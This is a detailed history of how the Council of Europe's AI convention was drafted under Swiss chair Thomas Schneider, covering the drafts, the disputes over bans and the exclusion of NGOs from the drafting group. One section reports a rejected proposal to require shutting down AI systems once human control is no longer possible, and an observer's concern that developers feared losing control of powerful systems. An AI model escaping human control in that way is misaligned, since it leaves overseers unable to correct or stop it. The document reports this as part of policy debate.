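# Thomas Schneider and the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, 2019 to 2024

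## From the feasibility study to Schneider's election as chair, 2019 to April 2022

Thomas Schneider is a Swiss diplomat who chaired the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) from April 2022 to September 2024. While he was chair, the committee negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which commits the states that join it to keeping AI in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page, it is the first legally binding international treaty in its field. Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union were among the first to sign it, in Vilnius on 5 September.

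Schneider took over work that was already well advanced. From 2019 to 2021, a preparatory committee had examined whether an AI treaty was feasible and what it might contain. He had sat on its bureau, the small group that steers a committee between full meetings. Some of the questions that later divided the negotiators date from that period.

### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, founded in 1949. It is separate from the European Union, although its 46 member states include every EU country. It works mainly through treaties and does not pass laws. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights.

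A treaty usually starts with the Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies. The ministers give a committee of government representatives a mandate to draft a text, then adopt the result and open it for signature. A state is obliged to apply the treaty only once it has ratified it and the treaty has entered into force. The preparatory committee noted in the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020) that a government has no legal duty to ratify even a text it voted for or signed.

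States outside Europe can join too. In general, the Committee of Ministers invites a non-member to accede once all existing parties have agreed. The preparatory committee counted 64 parties to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and 55 to Convention 108, the data protection treaty, when the organisation had 47 members.

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the EU (2022). The Act is a regulation that sets common rules for AI systems across the 27 EU member states. A regulation applies directly to companies and public bodies in those states, whereas a Council of Europe treaty binds only the states that choose to join it and generally needs national law to carry it out.

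### CAHAI and the gaps in existing law

On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up a preparatory body, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI). CAHAI was to examine, after broad consultation, whether a legal framework on AI was feasible and what elements it could have, but not to negotiate one.

Justicia's *Council of Europe starts work on legally-binding AI treaty* (2020) reported that all 47 member states, including Russia, attended an online meeting in July 2020. Delegates from the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, Israel and the Vatican also took part, as did experts from civil society, universities and business. The main non-European participants were therefore involved almost two years before treaty negotiations began. Gregor Strojin, an adviser at Slovenia's Supreme Court, chaired CAHAI in its last phase.

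CAHAI adopted its feasibility study at a meeting from 15 to 17 December 2020, attended online by more than 200 people, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020). The study is dated 17 December.

The study found that existing law, including human rights treaties, already applied to AI. But most of the relevant rules predated the wide use of AI systems, and CAHAI thought they fit poorly in several places. Many rights are too general to settle the questions that AI raises. The right to a fair trial, for instance, does not spell out whether a defendant may inspect and challenge evidence from an AI system, so judges could reach different answers. Discrimination law is also weak where an algorithm sorts people into groups that match no protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, and treats some of them unfairly, for example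 by charging them more.

Other safeguards, including human oversight, technical robustness and the duty to explain a decision, had no explicit legal basis. Convention 108+, the modernised data protection treaty, gives people some protection against automated decisions, but it covers only personal data and only decisions that a system takes entirely alone. CAHAI warned that a hurried official's cursory review of the output might be enough to make this protection worthless.

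CAHAI also looked at harm to society as a whole. A person whose rights an AI system has breached can go to court, but courts can do much less about damage to an election or to democratic institutions. Alongside its human rights argument, CAHAI argued that unclear rules discourage useful innovation and that differing national rules hinder cross-border trade.

### Which kind of legal instrument

CAHAI then compared the forms that a response could take. An additional protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would have shown the strongest commitment, but it was poorly suited to detailed requirements and would have sent technical disputes to a court that already had too many cases. Amending Convention 108+ or the Budapest Convention would have let national data protection authorities and other existing networks take on enforcement. But each treaty covers only part of the subject, and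 states had finished revising Convention 108 as recently as 2018. CAHAI considered combining the two approaches but worried about how long that would take.

Guidelines, codes of conduct and certification schemes are quick to adopt and easy to revise. CAHAI wanted them as a supplement but judged them insufficient on their own because nobody can enforce them.

That left a new treaty, which could be either a convention or a framework convention. Both are binding under international law. An ordinary convention typically sets out specific rights and obligations, while a framework convention commits states to broad principles and aims and leaves them considerable room to decide how to meet them. The Council of Europe's framework convention on national minorities is an example. After ratifying a framework convention, a state normally has to pass further legislation before a person can invoke a right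 under it in a national court.

The case for the looser form was mostly about participation. CAHAI reasoned that states might refuse to sign a text that was too rigid, or might sign it and then not apply it. Rigid rules could also hold back research if many states accepted them. With the looser form, states could begin with a general treaty and add detailed protocols later. But precise common rules give individuals stronger protection and make companies' obligations clearer, and a general treaty with protocols could become complicated, particularly as each protocol needs its own ratifications.

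CAHAI concluded that the framework would probably combine binding and non-binding instruments, that the binding part could be a convention or a framework convention applying across all sectors, and that it should not be overly prescriptive. It also warned that without wider support from international actors, such as the observer states, even a treaty could leave the world with divergent rules. CAHAI had therefore made the arguments for flexible wording and for bringing in non-Europeans sixteen months before Schneider's election. As a bureau member he may well have helped shape them, but they were the position of a committee in which every member state had a seat, so it would be wrong to treat them as his invention.

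### The "Possible elements" paper

CAHAI spent 2021 working on the content of a possible legal framework. It held a public consultation in the spring and adopted its final paper at its last meeting, from 30 November to 2 December (Council of Europe, *The CAHAI held its 6th and final plenary meeting*). CAHAI's own version of the paper is dated 3 December 2021. The version for the ministers, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), is dated 17 December 2021 and went on the agenda of a meeting of their deputies on 16 February 2022.

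The paper was firmer about form than the feasibility study. CAHAI now recommended a legally binding "transversal" instrument, one that applies across all sectors. It said the instrument should cover the design, development and use of AI by public and private actors, with stricter requirements where the risk is greater. CAHAI leaned towards a mix of direct rights for individuals and obligations for states, which is closer to an ordinary convention than to a framework one.

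Some of the proposals were quite specific:

- States should be able to ban or suspend uses that pose an unacceptable risk, but only where no other equally effective measure is available. CAHAI singled out some biometric systems, especially those that lead to mass surveillance, and social scoring that determines access to essential services.
- People should have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Where public authorities use AI to take or inform a decision, people should have a right to human review, subject to exceptions.
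- Each state should have an independent supervisory authority, and whistle-blowers should have legal protection.
- A separate, non-binding method, HUDERIA, should help to assess a system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Every system would get an initial review, and only those with clear signs of risk would need the full assessment.

CAHAI also recommended drafting the treaty so that states outside Europe could easily join if they shared the Council of Europe's standards. It argued that AI companies and researchers work across borders and that a treaty with more parties would do more good.

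In the paper, CAHAI left some hard questions for the next committee. The treaty could not cover national defence, which is outside the Council of Europe's remit under its founding statute. CAHAI declined to say whether the treaty should cover national security or "dual use" systems, which have both civilian and military purposes, and noted only that there might be difficulties. It wanted more study of civil liability, which determines who pays when an AI system causes damage. It named candidates for a ban but did not propose a definite list, and it deferred detailed rules on deepfakes and the micro-targeting of voters to possible later instruments.

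Civil society groups were unhappy with this outcome. AlgorithmWatch, which had been an official observer in CAHAI, complained in its *Joint Statement ahead of negotiations on legal framework on AI* that the recommendations fell short of what human rights protection required. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published the same coalition's demands in *New Committee on Artificial Intelligence launches negotiations in the Council of Europe* (2022), on the day the new committee first met. The coalition wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI and civilian uses of dual-use systems. It also asked the CAI to continue and strengthen CAHAI's practice of including civil society.

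### The mandate of the new committee

The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021) contains the terms of reference for CAHAI's successor. They ran from 1 January 2022 to the end of 2024, with the last year provisional. The ministers told the CAI to "establish an international negotiation process" and to draw up a legal framework that would favour innovation and follow the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The ministers added the aim of innovation before the CAI had a chair. CAHAI's 2019 mandate, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, includes the same three standards but does not mention innovation.

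The CAI also had to consult international partners to ensure "a global view of the subject", a phrase whose implications were later disputed. The ministers were cautious about the form of the instrument. Under the terms, the framework "can" include a binding instrument, but they did not instruct the CAI to write one.

The committee's deadline was 15 November 2023, which was tight for a treaty. It finished its text in March 2024, about four months late. Its resources were also modest: the budget provided for three full meetings in 2022 and four in 2023, with one and a half Secretariat posts to support them.

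Each member state had one vote. The EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the Holy See could send non-voting representatives, as could Israel, some internet companies and the civil society organisations that had observed CAHAI.

### Schneider's election in Rome and the decision in Turin

Schneider came to the job from internet governance. The OECD's speaker profile *Thomas Schneider* describes him as an ambassador and director of international affairs at the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. He has coordinated Switzerland's follow-up to the UN World Summit on the Information Society since 2003. From 2014 to 2017 he chaired the Governmental Advisory Committee of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. The US government gave up its oversight of ICANN's central technical functions during those years, and the profile credits Schneider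 with negotiating the compromise among governments on that change. Such profiles are not neutral, but the post itself required him to find common ground among states that disagreed sharply about the internet.

Schneider also chaired the Council of Europe's Steering Committee on Media and Information Society in 2018 and 2019, served as the committee's vice-chair for the next two years, and sat on CAHAI's bureau from 2019 to 2021.

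The CAI met for the first time in Rome from 4 to 6 April 2022, with some delegates online. Russia had ceased to be a member of the Council of Europe on 16 March. The organisation's *List of Decisions* (2022) records delegates from 44 of the 46 remaining members and from all six states that had observed CAHAI. Microsoft, IBM, AT&T and Telefónica sent representatives, but Google, Facebook and Apple did not, although they had the right to attend.

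Bjørn Berge, the organisation's Deputy Secretary General, told delegates in *Opening of the First Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* that the aim was to "regulate as much as necessary, not as much as possible". He said he believed the member states wanted an instrument that neither over-regulated nor stifled innovation. He hoped for a convention, but reminded the committee that the ministers had not yet decided on one.

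The committee elected Schneider as chair for one year, renewable once, and Strojin as vice-chair, so two people from CAHAI led its successor. It then recommended unanimously that the instrument should be legally binding and open to interested non-member states. It also instructed the Chair to prepare a draft well before the next full meeting in September, and invited delegations to comment in writing. This gave Schneider considerable influence over the starting point, since governments would be responding to his text rather than to rival national proposals, but the draft had to take account of whatever the ministers decided in the meantime.

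The foreign ministers met in Turin on 19 and 20 May 2022. On 20 May they welcomed the CAI's unanimous recommendation and told their deputies to proceed quickly, but they did not settle what kind of treaty it should be. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2022) records that Jan Kleijssen, the Secretariat's director for the information society, told the CAI's bureau the result four days later. Talks on the kind of treaty were still going on, so the draft could not go out to delegations until the end of June.

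The deputies issued their follow-up decision on 30 June. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) quotes the decision, under which the CAI was to write a binding, transversal instrument "focused on general common principles", conducive to innovation and open to non-members. The deputies used both "convention" and "framework convention" for the type of treaty, leaving the choice open. Schneider's first proposed text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), bears the same date and also left the choice open by putting "Framework" in square brackets.

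## The successive drafts, from June 2022 to adoption in May 2024

The treaty went through five versions in just under two years. Schneider and the Secretariat wrote the first three. The committee then took over the drafting, although some of Schneider's wording lasted until the final round. Delegations went through the text in three "readings", each a complete pass over the articles, which they finished in June 2023, December 2023 and March 2024.

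### The zero draft of June 2022

The cover of the Council of Europe's zero draft is marked "restricted" and "Proposal by the Chair". The draft went to everyone in the committee, including the organisations with observer status, but not to the public. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, now has a copy on its website.

The draft had 28 articles and covered both public bodies and private companies, leaving out only national defence. It would have given people the right to know whether they were dealing with a machine, and the right to have a human review any decision affecting their rights that an AI system took or substantially informed. Each state would have needed an independent supervisory authority, and none could have opted out of a provision by entering a reservation. States would also have had to base their risk assessments on a common model in an appendix, which so far contained only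 the words "Under development".

Delegations first discussed the draft in Strasbourg from 21 to 23 September 2022. According to the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023), Schneider took them through it chapter by chapter and asked for questions, preferably general ones. Some delegations, particularly from outside Europe, wanted to agree on the overall direction before going into detail. They also wanted principles that reflected more than a European point of view. Others warned against burdening innovation and urged caution about how binding each provision should be.

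The EU had not yet authorised anyone to negotiate for it. Until it did, neither the European Commission nor any of the 27 member states could take an official position on the draft, and they could only ask questions. Those states held more than half of the committee's 46 votes, so the September meeting could hardly have been a negotiation.

Delegations also discussed at length how much to tell the public. Some wanted to describe the draft publicly only after the committee had agreed on its main elements. The draft stayed restricted, but the committee recirculated an outline from its first meeting, which delegations could publish if they wished.

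The committee moved its next meeting from late November to January because many delegations needed more time to coordinate their positions at home and some had clashing events. It therefore held only two of the three full meetings budgeted for 2022.

### The revised zero draft of January 2023

Schneider finished a second version, with the Secretariat's support, days before the January meeting. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is dated 6 January 2023. The committee had posted it on its webpage by early February, according to the European Commission's *Negotiations for an international convention on AI proceed* (2023).

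The Commission called this text simply "the zero draft". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group with observer status, used the same name in the chronology in its *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). This probably explains the common belief that the first zero draft dates from 2023, although that draft is six months older than this text.

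The new version had 38 articles, with separate chapters on public authorities and on essential services such as health, housing and finance. It kept the right to human review but dropped the common model for risk assessment. States would instead have to give AI developers and users "effective guidance" on identifying and reducing risks.

Schneider told the committee that he regretted sending the text so late, according to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023). He asked only whether the draft could serve as the basis for negotiation from February, not for comments on its substance. The committee agreed, but delegations reserved their positions on both the changes and the original provisions, so anything Schneider had cut could formally still be restored.

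At the same meeting the committee decided to negotiate HUDERIA, the risk assessment method, separately from the treaty. Schneider argued that both were too complex and important to handle together. He proposed three levels: a general duty in the treaty to assess risks, a non-binding method to guide states, and a practical model they could use if they wished. Work on the method could continue until the end of 2024. The committee agreed, leaving the method's exact status for later. Schneider's revised draft had already reflected this arrangement before the committee agreed to it. The split took a long technical argument out of the treaty talks, but it also meant that no state would have to use the common method.

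EU representatives reported that the Council of the EU had by then authorised the Commission to negotiate on matters within the Union's exclusive competence. In February the Commission, negotiating for the Union, favoured national supervisory authorities and an effective system for following up on the treaty. It also had a strong interest in keeping the treaty consistent with the AI Act, through which it expected to implement the treaty in EU law.

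### A later deadline

The first reading lasted until 2 June 2023. By its last meeting, delegations were asking for the text to take account of large language models. OpenAI had made these models famous by releasing ChatGPT five months after Schneider's first draft.

In January one Secretariat director spoke of finishing by September 2023, while Schneider worked to the official deadline of 15 November. The Council of Europe's *6th Plenary Meeting* (2023) records that in June Patrick Penninckx, who headed the Secretariat's information society department, told delegations that the work would run into early 2024. Many delegations thought the planned meetings were too few for such a complex text.

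The new date was chosen because the Secretariat wanted ministers to adopt the treaty at a session on 16 and 17 May 2024, during the Council of Europe's 75th anniversary. According to the Council of Europe's *6th Bureau Meeting* (2023), that meant finishing the text in the first half of March. The committee also gained a meeting in December. It held six full meetings in 2023, two more than originally budgeted, and the Drafting Group, open only to potential parties to the treaty, met informally in between.

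### The Consolidated Working Draft of July 2023

In June the committee asked Schneider to combine the results of the first reading into a new text, again with the Secretariat's help. This time the bureau decided in advance to put the draft online a week after delegations received it. It came out on 7 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

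The title no longer had square brackets around "Framework". In May 2023 the heads of state and government, meeting in Reykjavik, had called for the completion of a "Framework Convention".

The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) combines provisions that had the committee's preliminary agreement with proposals by Schneider that the committee had not yet discussed, which are marked with an asterisk. In the first six chapters, which contain most of the obligations, 19 of the 22 articles have an asterisk, so Schneider was still the author of most of the text a year after the zero draft. The other three articles deal with the treaty's purpose, non-discrimination in applying it, and each state's freedom to grant wider protection.

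His new wording was also more general. The right to human review had become a duty to ensure "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" under existing law. A separate article on public health and the environment had disappeared.

### The committee takes over, October to December 2023

The second reading began at the end of October with the first four chapters. Some delegations wanted to restore the article on health and the environment, and others asked for protection for whistle-blowers. The Drafting Group then told Schneider and the Secretariat to turn the comments into proposals before an online meeting on 14 November, according to the Council of Europe's *7th Plenary Meeting* (2023).

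The formal change came at the eighth meeting, from 5 to 8 December. The Secretariat explained that the aim was a draft "prepared by the Committee, rather than by the Chair and Secretariat", as the basis for the third reading (Council of Europe, *8th Plenary Meeting*, 2023). The Drafting Group revised all eight chapters in the first two days, and the Plenary discussed the result in the next two. The committee then instructed the Secretariat to write up what delegations had negotiated.

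The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is dated 18 December. The Secretariat sent it to the whole committee that day, without the restriction on the original zero draft, and Digital Policy Alert gives the same publication date. The draft's cover describes it as the outcome of the CAI's second reading and does not mention the Chair. The Secretariat labelled the passages where it had suggested its own wording.

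The draft still left much open, with three options for the treaty's scope, including how far it should cover private companies, and several more on national security. But delegations had agreed on a definition of AI, taken from the OECD's revised definition of November 2023. The article on health was back, with "and the environment" in brackets, and an article on whistle-blowers was also in brackets.

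The article on managing risks was almost identical to Schneider's July version, except that it was now in brackets. His wording was still the starting point wherever delegations had not agreed on an alternative.

### Approval in March and adoption in May 2024

Schneider opened the third reading in January 2024 by asking delegations to stop making new proposals. The circulated text showed settled passages in black and disputed ones in red. He wanted delegations to leave the black text alone and look for compromises on the red, according to the Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting* (2024). With seven weeks left, he had little choice if the treaty was to be ready for May, but his request made it harder to introduce ideas that were not already in the draft.

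The committee approved the text at its tenth meeting, from 11 to 14 March. The Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024) also records a statement by the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, which expressed concern about the text's contents and how the committee had examined them. CAIDP joined the statement, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, joined part of it.

The text went to the Committee of Ministers on 15 March. Five days later the ministers asked for an opinion from the Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of national parliamentarians. Its rapporteur, Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir of Iceland (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed the treaty but complained that some of the final compromises had reached the Plenary with "no time for meaningful analysis and debate". Her amendments sought to restore provisions dropped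 since December: articles on health and the environment and on whistle-blowers, and a mention of human review. In the text sent to the Assembly, health and the environment appeared in the preamble, which creates no obligations.

The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) states that no provision "is intended to create new human rights". The treaty is meant to help states apply their existing obligations to AI, which they can do through existing laws or new ones. In September 2022, by contrast, Schneider and the Secretariat had presented the zero draft's procedural safeguards as raising the question of new rights.

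### From named bans to a duty to assess

The rules on banning AI systems changed repeatedly over the same period. The zero draft had two articles on the subject. One banned certain practices outright:

- the use of biometrics by public authorities "to identify, categorise or infer emotions of individuals";
- social scoring that determined access to essential services and led to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages;
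- any other use by public authorities that was incompatible with the core values of democratic societies, had no legitimate aim and was unnecessary.

Schneider had gone further than CAHAI with this list. The first item could mean any biometric identification of people, including police face recognition, or only the identification of their emotions. The Secretariat's account of the September meeting refers to "certain emotion recognition" techniques, which suggests the narrower meaning.

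The other article covered systems not on the list. States had to make it possible to ban or suspend a system that posed an unacceptable risk, but only if no other measure could reduce that risk. They also needed an independent procedure for lifting the ban if the risk fell. Schneider and the Secretariat argued that this combination would leave states room for judgement and allow for future technology. Several delegations questioned where the "red lines" should be and how an unacceptable risk differed from a significant one.

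The revised zero draft removed the named practices and only required each state to provide for the possibility of a ban or moratorium where its own authorities considered one "appropriate and necessary". Governments had more freedom to impose bans, which no longer had to be a last resort, but they could also leave the power unused. The committee's reports do not identify who asked for the change. Schneider told the January meeting that the revised draft reflected comments from all delegations, including observers.

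The July 2023 version was somewhat stronger. It would have required states to "put in place mechanisms" for a moratorium, a ban or "other appropriate measures" against uses considered incompatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This was one of Schneider's own proposals, made after delegations had asked for a better formulation in June. The December draft kept the sentence, in brackets.

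The final text is weaker. According to the adoption announcement reproduced by CAIDP, states must "assess the need for" a moratorium, a ban or other measures where the risks of a use of AI may be incompatible with human rights standards. A state could therefore decide after this assessment that no ban is needed and still comply.

On the first day of the March meeting, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, objected to the draft's lack of clear prohibitions. The EDPS pointed to the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine, which has a separate protocol against human cloning. A similar protocol could add specific bans to the AI convention later.

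Ævarsdóttir's committee proposed a more immediate remedy, a duty to set up mechanisms for "a moratorium or ban or limitations". The wording was almost the same as Schneider's sentence of July 2023. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Assembly's proposed changes included such a provision. The ministers, however, kept the duty to assess. The loss matters most outside the EU, because the EU's AI Act has its own list of prohibited practices.

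### The proposal to shut down uncontrollable systems

At the December 2023 meeting, someone proposed a legal obligation to terminate AI systems "if human control was no longer possible". Delegations discussed it together with whether the clause on bans was enough to establish red lines. The Council of Europe's report of the meeting does not name the proposer.

One observer had raised a similar worry at the June meeting, six months earlier. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, said that some developers of powerful systems saw a risk of losing control over them, and she asked for a "principle of human agency over AI". ALLAI is therefore a possible source of the December proposal, but Muller had asked for a general principle, not a duty to shut systems down, and other delegations could have had the same idea.

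The draft of 18 December did not include the proposed clause, even in brackets. In January delegations discussed whether the definition of AI should reflect the risk of "diminished human agency and human control", and whether to add "human agency" to the article on dignity and autonomy. The Council of Europe's list of the issues raised at that meeting does not include a duty to terminate systems, and the adopted treaty has none. The closest passage in the Council of Europe's explanatory report is a description of a system's lifecycle, which notes that a decision to retire a system may come at any point while it is in operation but does not require anyone to make one.

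### The handover to Mario Hernández Ramos

Schneider handed over the chair at the committee's eleventh meeting, from 17 to 19 September 2024, two weeks after the first states signed the treaty. The committee elected Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain to succeed him until the end of 2025. Schneider stayed on as vice-chair.

Schneider had chaired the committee for longer than the rules seemed to allow, since his one-year term, even when renewed, should have ended in April 2024. The reports of the March and September meetings mention no formal extension. In the Council of Europe's *11th Plenary Meeting* (2024), a Secretariat director notes only that the mandates of the chair, vice-chair and seven bureau members "were up". The most likely explanation is that the committee elected its chairs at full meetings and held none between 14 March and 17 September, so he appears to have stayed in place until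 the next chance to vote.

When Hernández Ramos became chair, the committee still had to finish HUDERIA by the end of the year. Teams from seven countries had tried out the method that summer, and delegations now wanted its core cut to 25 pages at most. They also settled a question left open in January 2023 by deciding that the CAI itself would adopt the method and the ministers would only take note of it. In his message on the Council of Europe's committee page, Hernández Ramos called the work "a difficult challenge at all levels".

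## Who could take part in the drafting

NGOs and companies with observer status could attend and speak at the CAI's full meetings, known as the Plenary, but could not join the Drafting Group, where governments negotiated the wording. The committee set up this group in September 2022. When the talks ended in March 2024, some observers were still objecting to how the committee had run them.

### The decision of September 2022

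Schneider opened the discussion of working methods by calling for an inclusive approach. According to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting, some delegations then asked for a smaller "drafting group". Others wanted several parallel working groups, which sceptics thought would be too hard to coordinate. The committee decided that a single group of potential parties to the treaty would prepare the text and report to the Plenary.

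The rule admitted non-member states such as the United States, Canada and Japan, although they had no vote in the committee. Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay also qualified when they became observers in October 2023. NGOs and companies cannot sign treaties, so the rule excluded them, however long they had worked on the subject.

The Secretariat did not record which delegations had asked for the closed group, but other accounts point to the United States. The most specific is *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business association that attended the following meeting, in January 2023. According to the ICC, the United States proposed the closed group, and Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in support. The news outlet Euractiv, quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reported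 that the US wanted to stop countries' positions from becoming public. Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), which drew on interviews with seven people, including two members of the committee's bureau, also found that the US and the UK had pushed for confidentiality.

This is good evidence that the US asked for the closed group. Euractiv also claimed that the US put pressure on the Secretariat, but the evidence for that is weaker because it depends on anonymous sources.

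The EU's part is less clear. Hoxtell found that the European Commission at first favoured an open process and gave way when some EU states sided with the US and the UK. One of his sources for this was a Commission official, who had reason to favour that account. In a 2022 statement that AlgorithmWatch published, civil society groups also objected to an EU suggestion that the committee substantially revise its consultation process.

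The ICC and Euractiv both reported that the committee never formally approved the US proposal in September, but that the Secretariat recorded it in the minutes as a decision. In January the committee adopted those minutes with amendments and expressly upheld the decision, so the closed group had the committee's approval at least from then on.

### The NGOs' challenge in January 2023

Six organisations wrote to Schneider before the January meeting: AlgorithmWatch, CAIDP, Fair Trials, Homo Digitalis, the Istanbul Bar Association and the Conference of INGOs, which represents international NGOs at the Council of Europe. They asked the committee to admit them to the Drafting Group or at least let them watch. They argued that the exclusion went against the Council of Europe's own standards on civil participation, according to Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from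 process*, which relied on Euractiv's reporting.

At the meeting they pressed for their lesser request, to observe the drafting without speaking. Four member states supported closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's report. The ICC named Slovenia and Austria among the sympathetic delegations, but said the others agreed to keep the decision after the UK and the EU suggested it.

Only member states could vote to reverse the decision, and most of them, including Slovenia and Austria, belonged to the EU. Hoxtell describes the Commission as tightly managing the EU states' positions, so the Commission's stance probably ended any chance of a reversal. The committee took note of the NGOs' concerns but refused both requests. At the same meeting it granted observer status to four more organisations, including Equinet, the network of equality bodies, which gave them access to the Plenary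 but not to the drafting sessions.

### Schneider's reasons

Schneider told the meeting that openness mattered to the Council of Europe but did not require every discussion to be open to everyone. He pointed out that civil society, academics and companies had been extensively involved in CAHAI, whose work had informed his drafts.

His critics did not dispute the account of CAHAI. Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes, in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), wrote that civil society had taken part in all its meetings for two years. But CAHAI had only advised on what a treaty might contain, and governments were now deciding which of its ideas to keep. NGOs had asked to be present for that stage too, in AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)*, the day after CAHAI's last session.

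Schneider later gave a more practical reason, telling Swissinfo, the Swiss broadcaster's international service, in early 2024 that "the delegates need an environment they feel comfortable in" (*AI regulation*). He argued that without it they could not reach a compromise or convince their governments that they had done everything possible. In a 2024 essay for Chatham House, a London think tank, he also argued that future parties should draft the treaty because states would need their parliaments' approval to ratify it.

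The argument about ratification explains why governments should decide on the text, but not why an NGO could not sit silently in the room. The argument about compromise explains that exclusion, because a diplomat who gives ground in front of campaigners may have more trouble defending the concession at home. Officials also told Hoxtell that a states-only group would work faster and allow franker discussion, since countries' positions had been leaking. In January 2023 Statewatch published governments' leaked written comments on the zero draft, including a Swiss request to make the draft public.

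The cost of this privacy was that outsiders could not tell which government had conceded what, or hold it to account.

Rotenberg and his co-authors argued that the Council of Europe had already shown it could work differently. They wrote that civil society had been "welcome at the table" when states modernised the data protection convention. They believed that the committee had instead followed the example of the 2001 cybercrime convention, which dealt with cooperation between police forces. Swissinfo also makes the comparison with data protection, but confuses the original Convention 108, from 1981, with its modernised form, 108+, from 2018. The negotiation of 108+ is the relevant precedent, although states were revising an existing treaty and had less to settle than in a new one.

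### How a drafting cycle worked

Schneider's main answer to the NGOs was procedural. The Plenary would meet before and after every Drafting Group session, so observers could comment on the text as it developed. The committee endorsed his plan, under which an NGO would go through these steps:

1. At a Plenary, the NGO could comment on the current text and propose wording for the Drafting Group session immediately afterwards.
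2. The Drafting Group met without the NGO and revised the text.
3. Within a few days, the NGO received the new wording and the reasons for the changes.
4. It could send further comments and proposed wording until the next Plenary, and raise them again there before the next drafting session.

In January, for example, the Drafting Group took up the treaty's final provisions, such as those on how states join. The committee told the Secretariat to send the result, with explanatory remarks, to the Plenary for its meeting on 1 February, less than three weeks later. The Drafting Group planned to work on the oversight chapter next. In April, ENNHRI and Equinet, the networks of human rights institutions and equality bodies, responded to that chapter by calling for "robust and independent oversight and enforcement" in their *Joint ENNHRI-Equinet Statement to the Council of Europe Committee on Artificial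 Intelligence* (2023).

So observers had repeated chances to propose wording. Biometric Update's report that observers would not see the final text until the Plenary had adopted it does not match the procedure. Observers were at a disadvantage because they were absent when governments made the choices. An NGO could submit a sentence, but it could not answer objections or suggest a weaker version that might have won support. If the group rejected the sentence, the NGO could try again at the next Plenary, but by then governments might have reached a compromise they were unwilling to reopen. Critics of the process told Swissinfo that NGOs found it impossible to correct such compromises.

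Confidentiality also made the comment periods less useful. Hoxtell reports that the Drafting Group's documents were classified, which limited how far NGOs and business associations could consult their members. These groups also had little time to respond. NGOs often repeated their comments aloud in the Plenary to make sure the committee had acknowledged them.

The restrictions also affected public debate. In April 2023, three months after the Drafting Group had started work, the NGO Global Partners Digital published a detailed analysis, *First thoughts on the revised zero draft*. Although the NGO had observer status, it based the analysis solely on public documents, so the analysis dealt with Schneider's January text.

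### The changes of late 2023

The promised sequence was not followed in the summer of 2023, when the Drafting Group held informal meetings on 12 July and on 6 and 7 September but the Plenary did not meet between early June and 24 October. Schneider wrote in his Chatham House essay that stakeholders could comment orally and in writing "before and after every drafting group meeting". That is hard to reconcile with the gap between Plenary meetings, at least for oral comments.

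On 4 July a group of observers wrote to Schneider and the Secretariat that they "deeply regret" their exclusion, according to ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). They also objected to the exclusion of "Council of Europe member participants", which probably meant the organisation's own bodies.

On 4 October Schneider and the bureau met delegations from outside the Drafting Group. He described the results of the two informal sessions and, with the Secretariat, answered questions, according to the Council of Europe's report of the October Plenary. This gave observers information they had lacked, but only after the drafting had taken place. At the Plenary, the committee instructed the Drafting Group to take the Plenary's comments and proposals into account. By then delegations could also speak online, which helped organisations that could not afford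 regular trips to Strasbourg.

For its December meeting, the committee moved the drafting session ahead of the Plenary. Hanne Juncher, a Secretariat director, said this would give delegations outside the drafting group the best chance of being heard. Observers could now discuss new wording with the governments that had just written it, before the Secretariat prepared the next draft.

But they had very little time to read it. The Secretariat sent out all eight revised chapters the day before the Plenary, according to the Council of Europe's report. An NGO with one or two staff working on the subject would have struggled to check the changes, let alone consult a lawyer. The new order was still an improvement on commenting weeks later, and it came early enough to affect the final reading.

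### What observers managed to change

Two of the Plenary's proposals, on whistle-blowers and on health and the environment, led to articles in the December draft, but both were gone by March. The Secretariat attributed these proposals to "delegations", a term that covered both governments and observers, so NGOs may have had government allies from the start.

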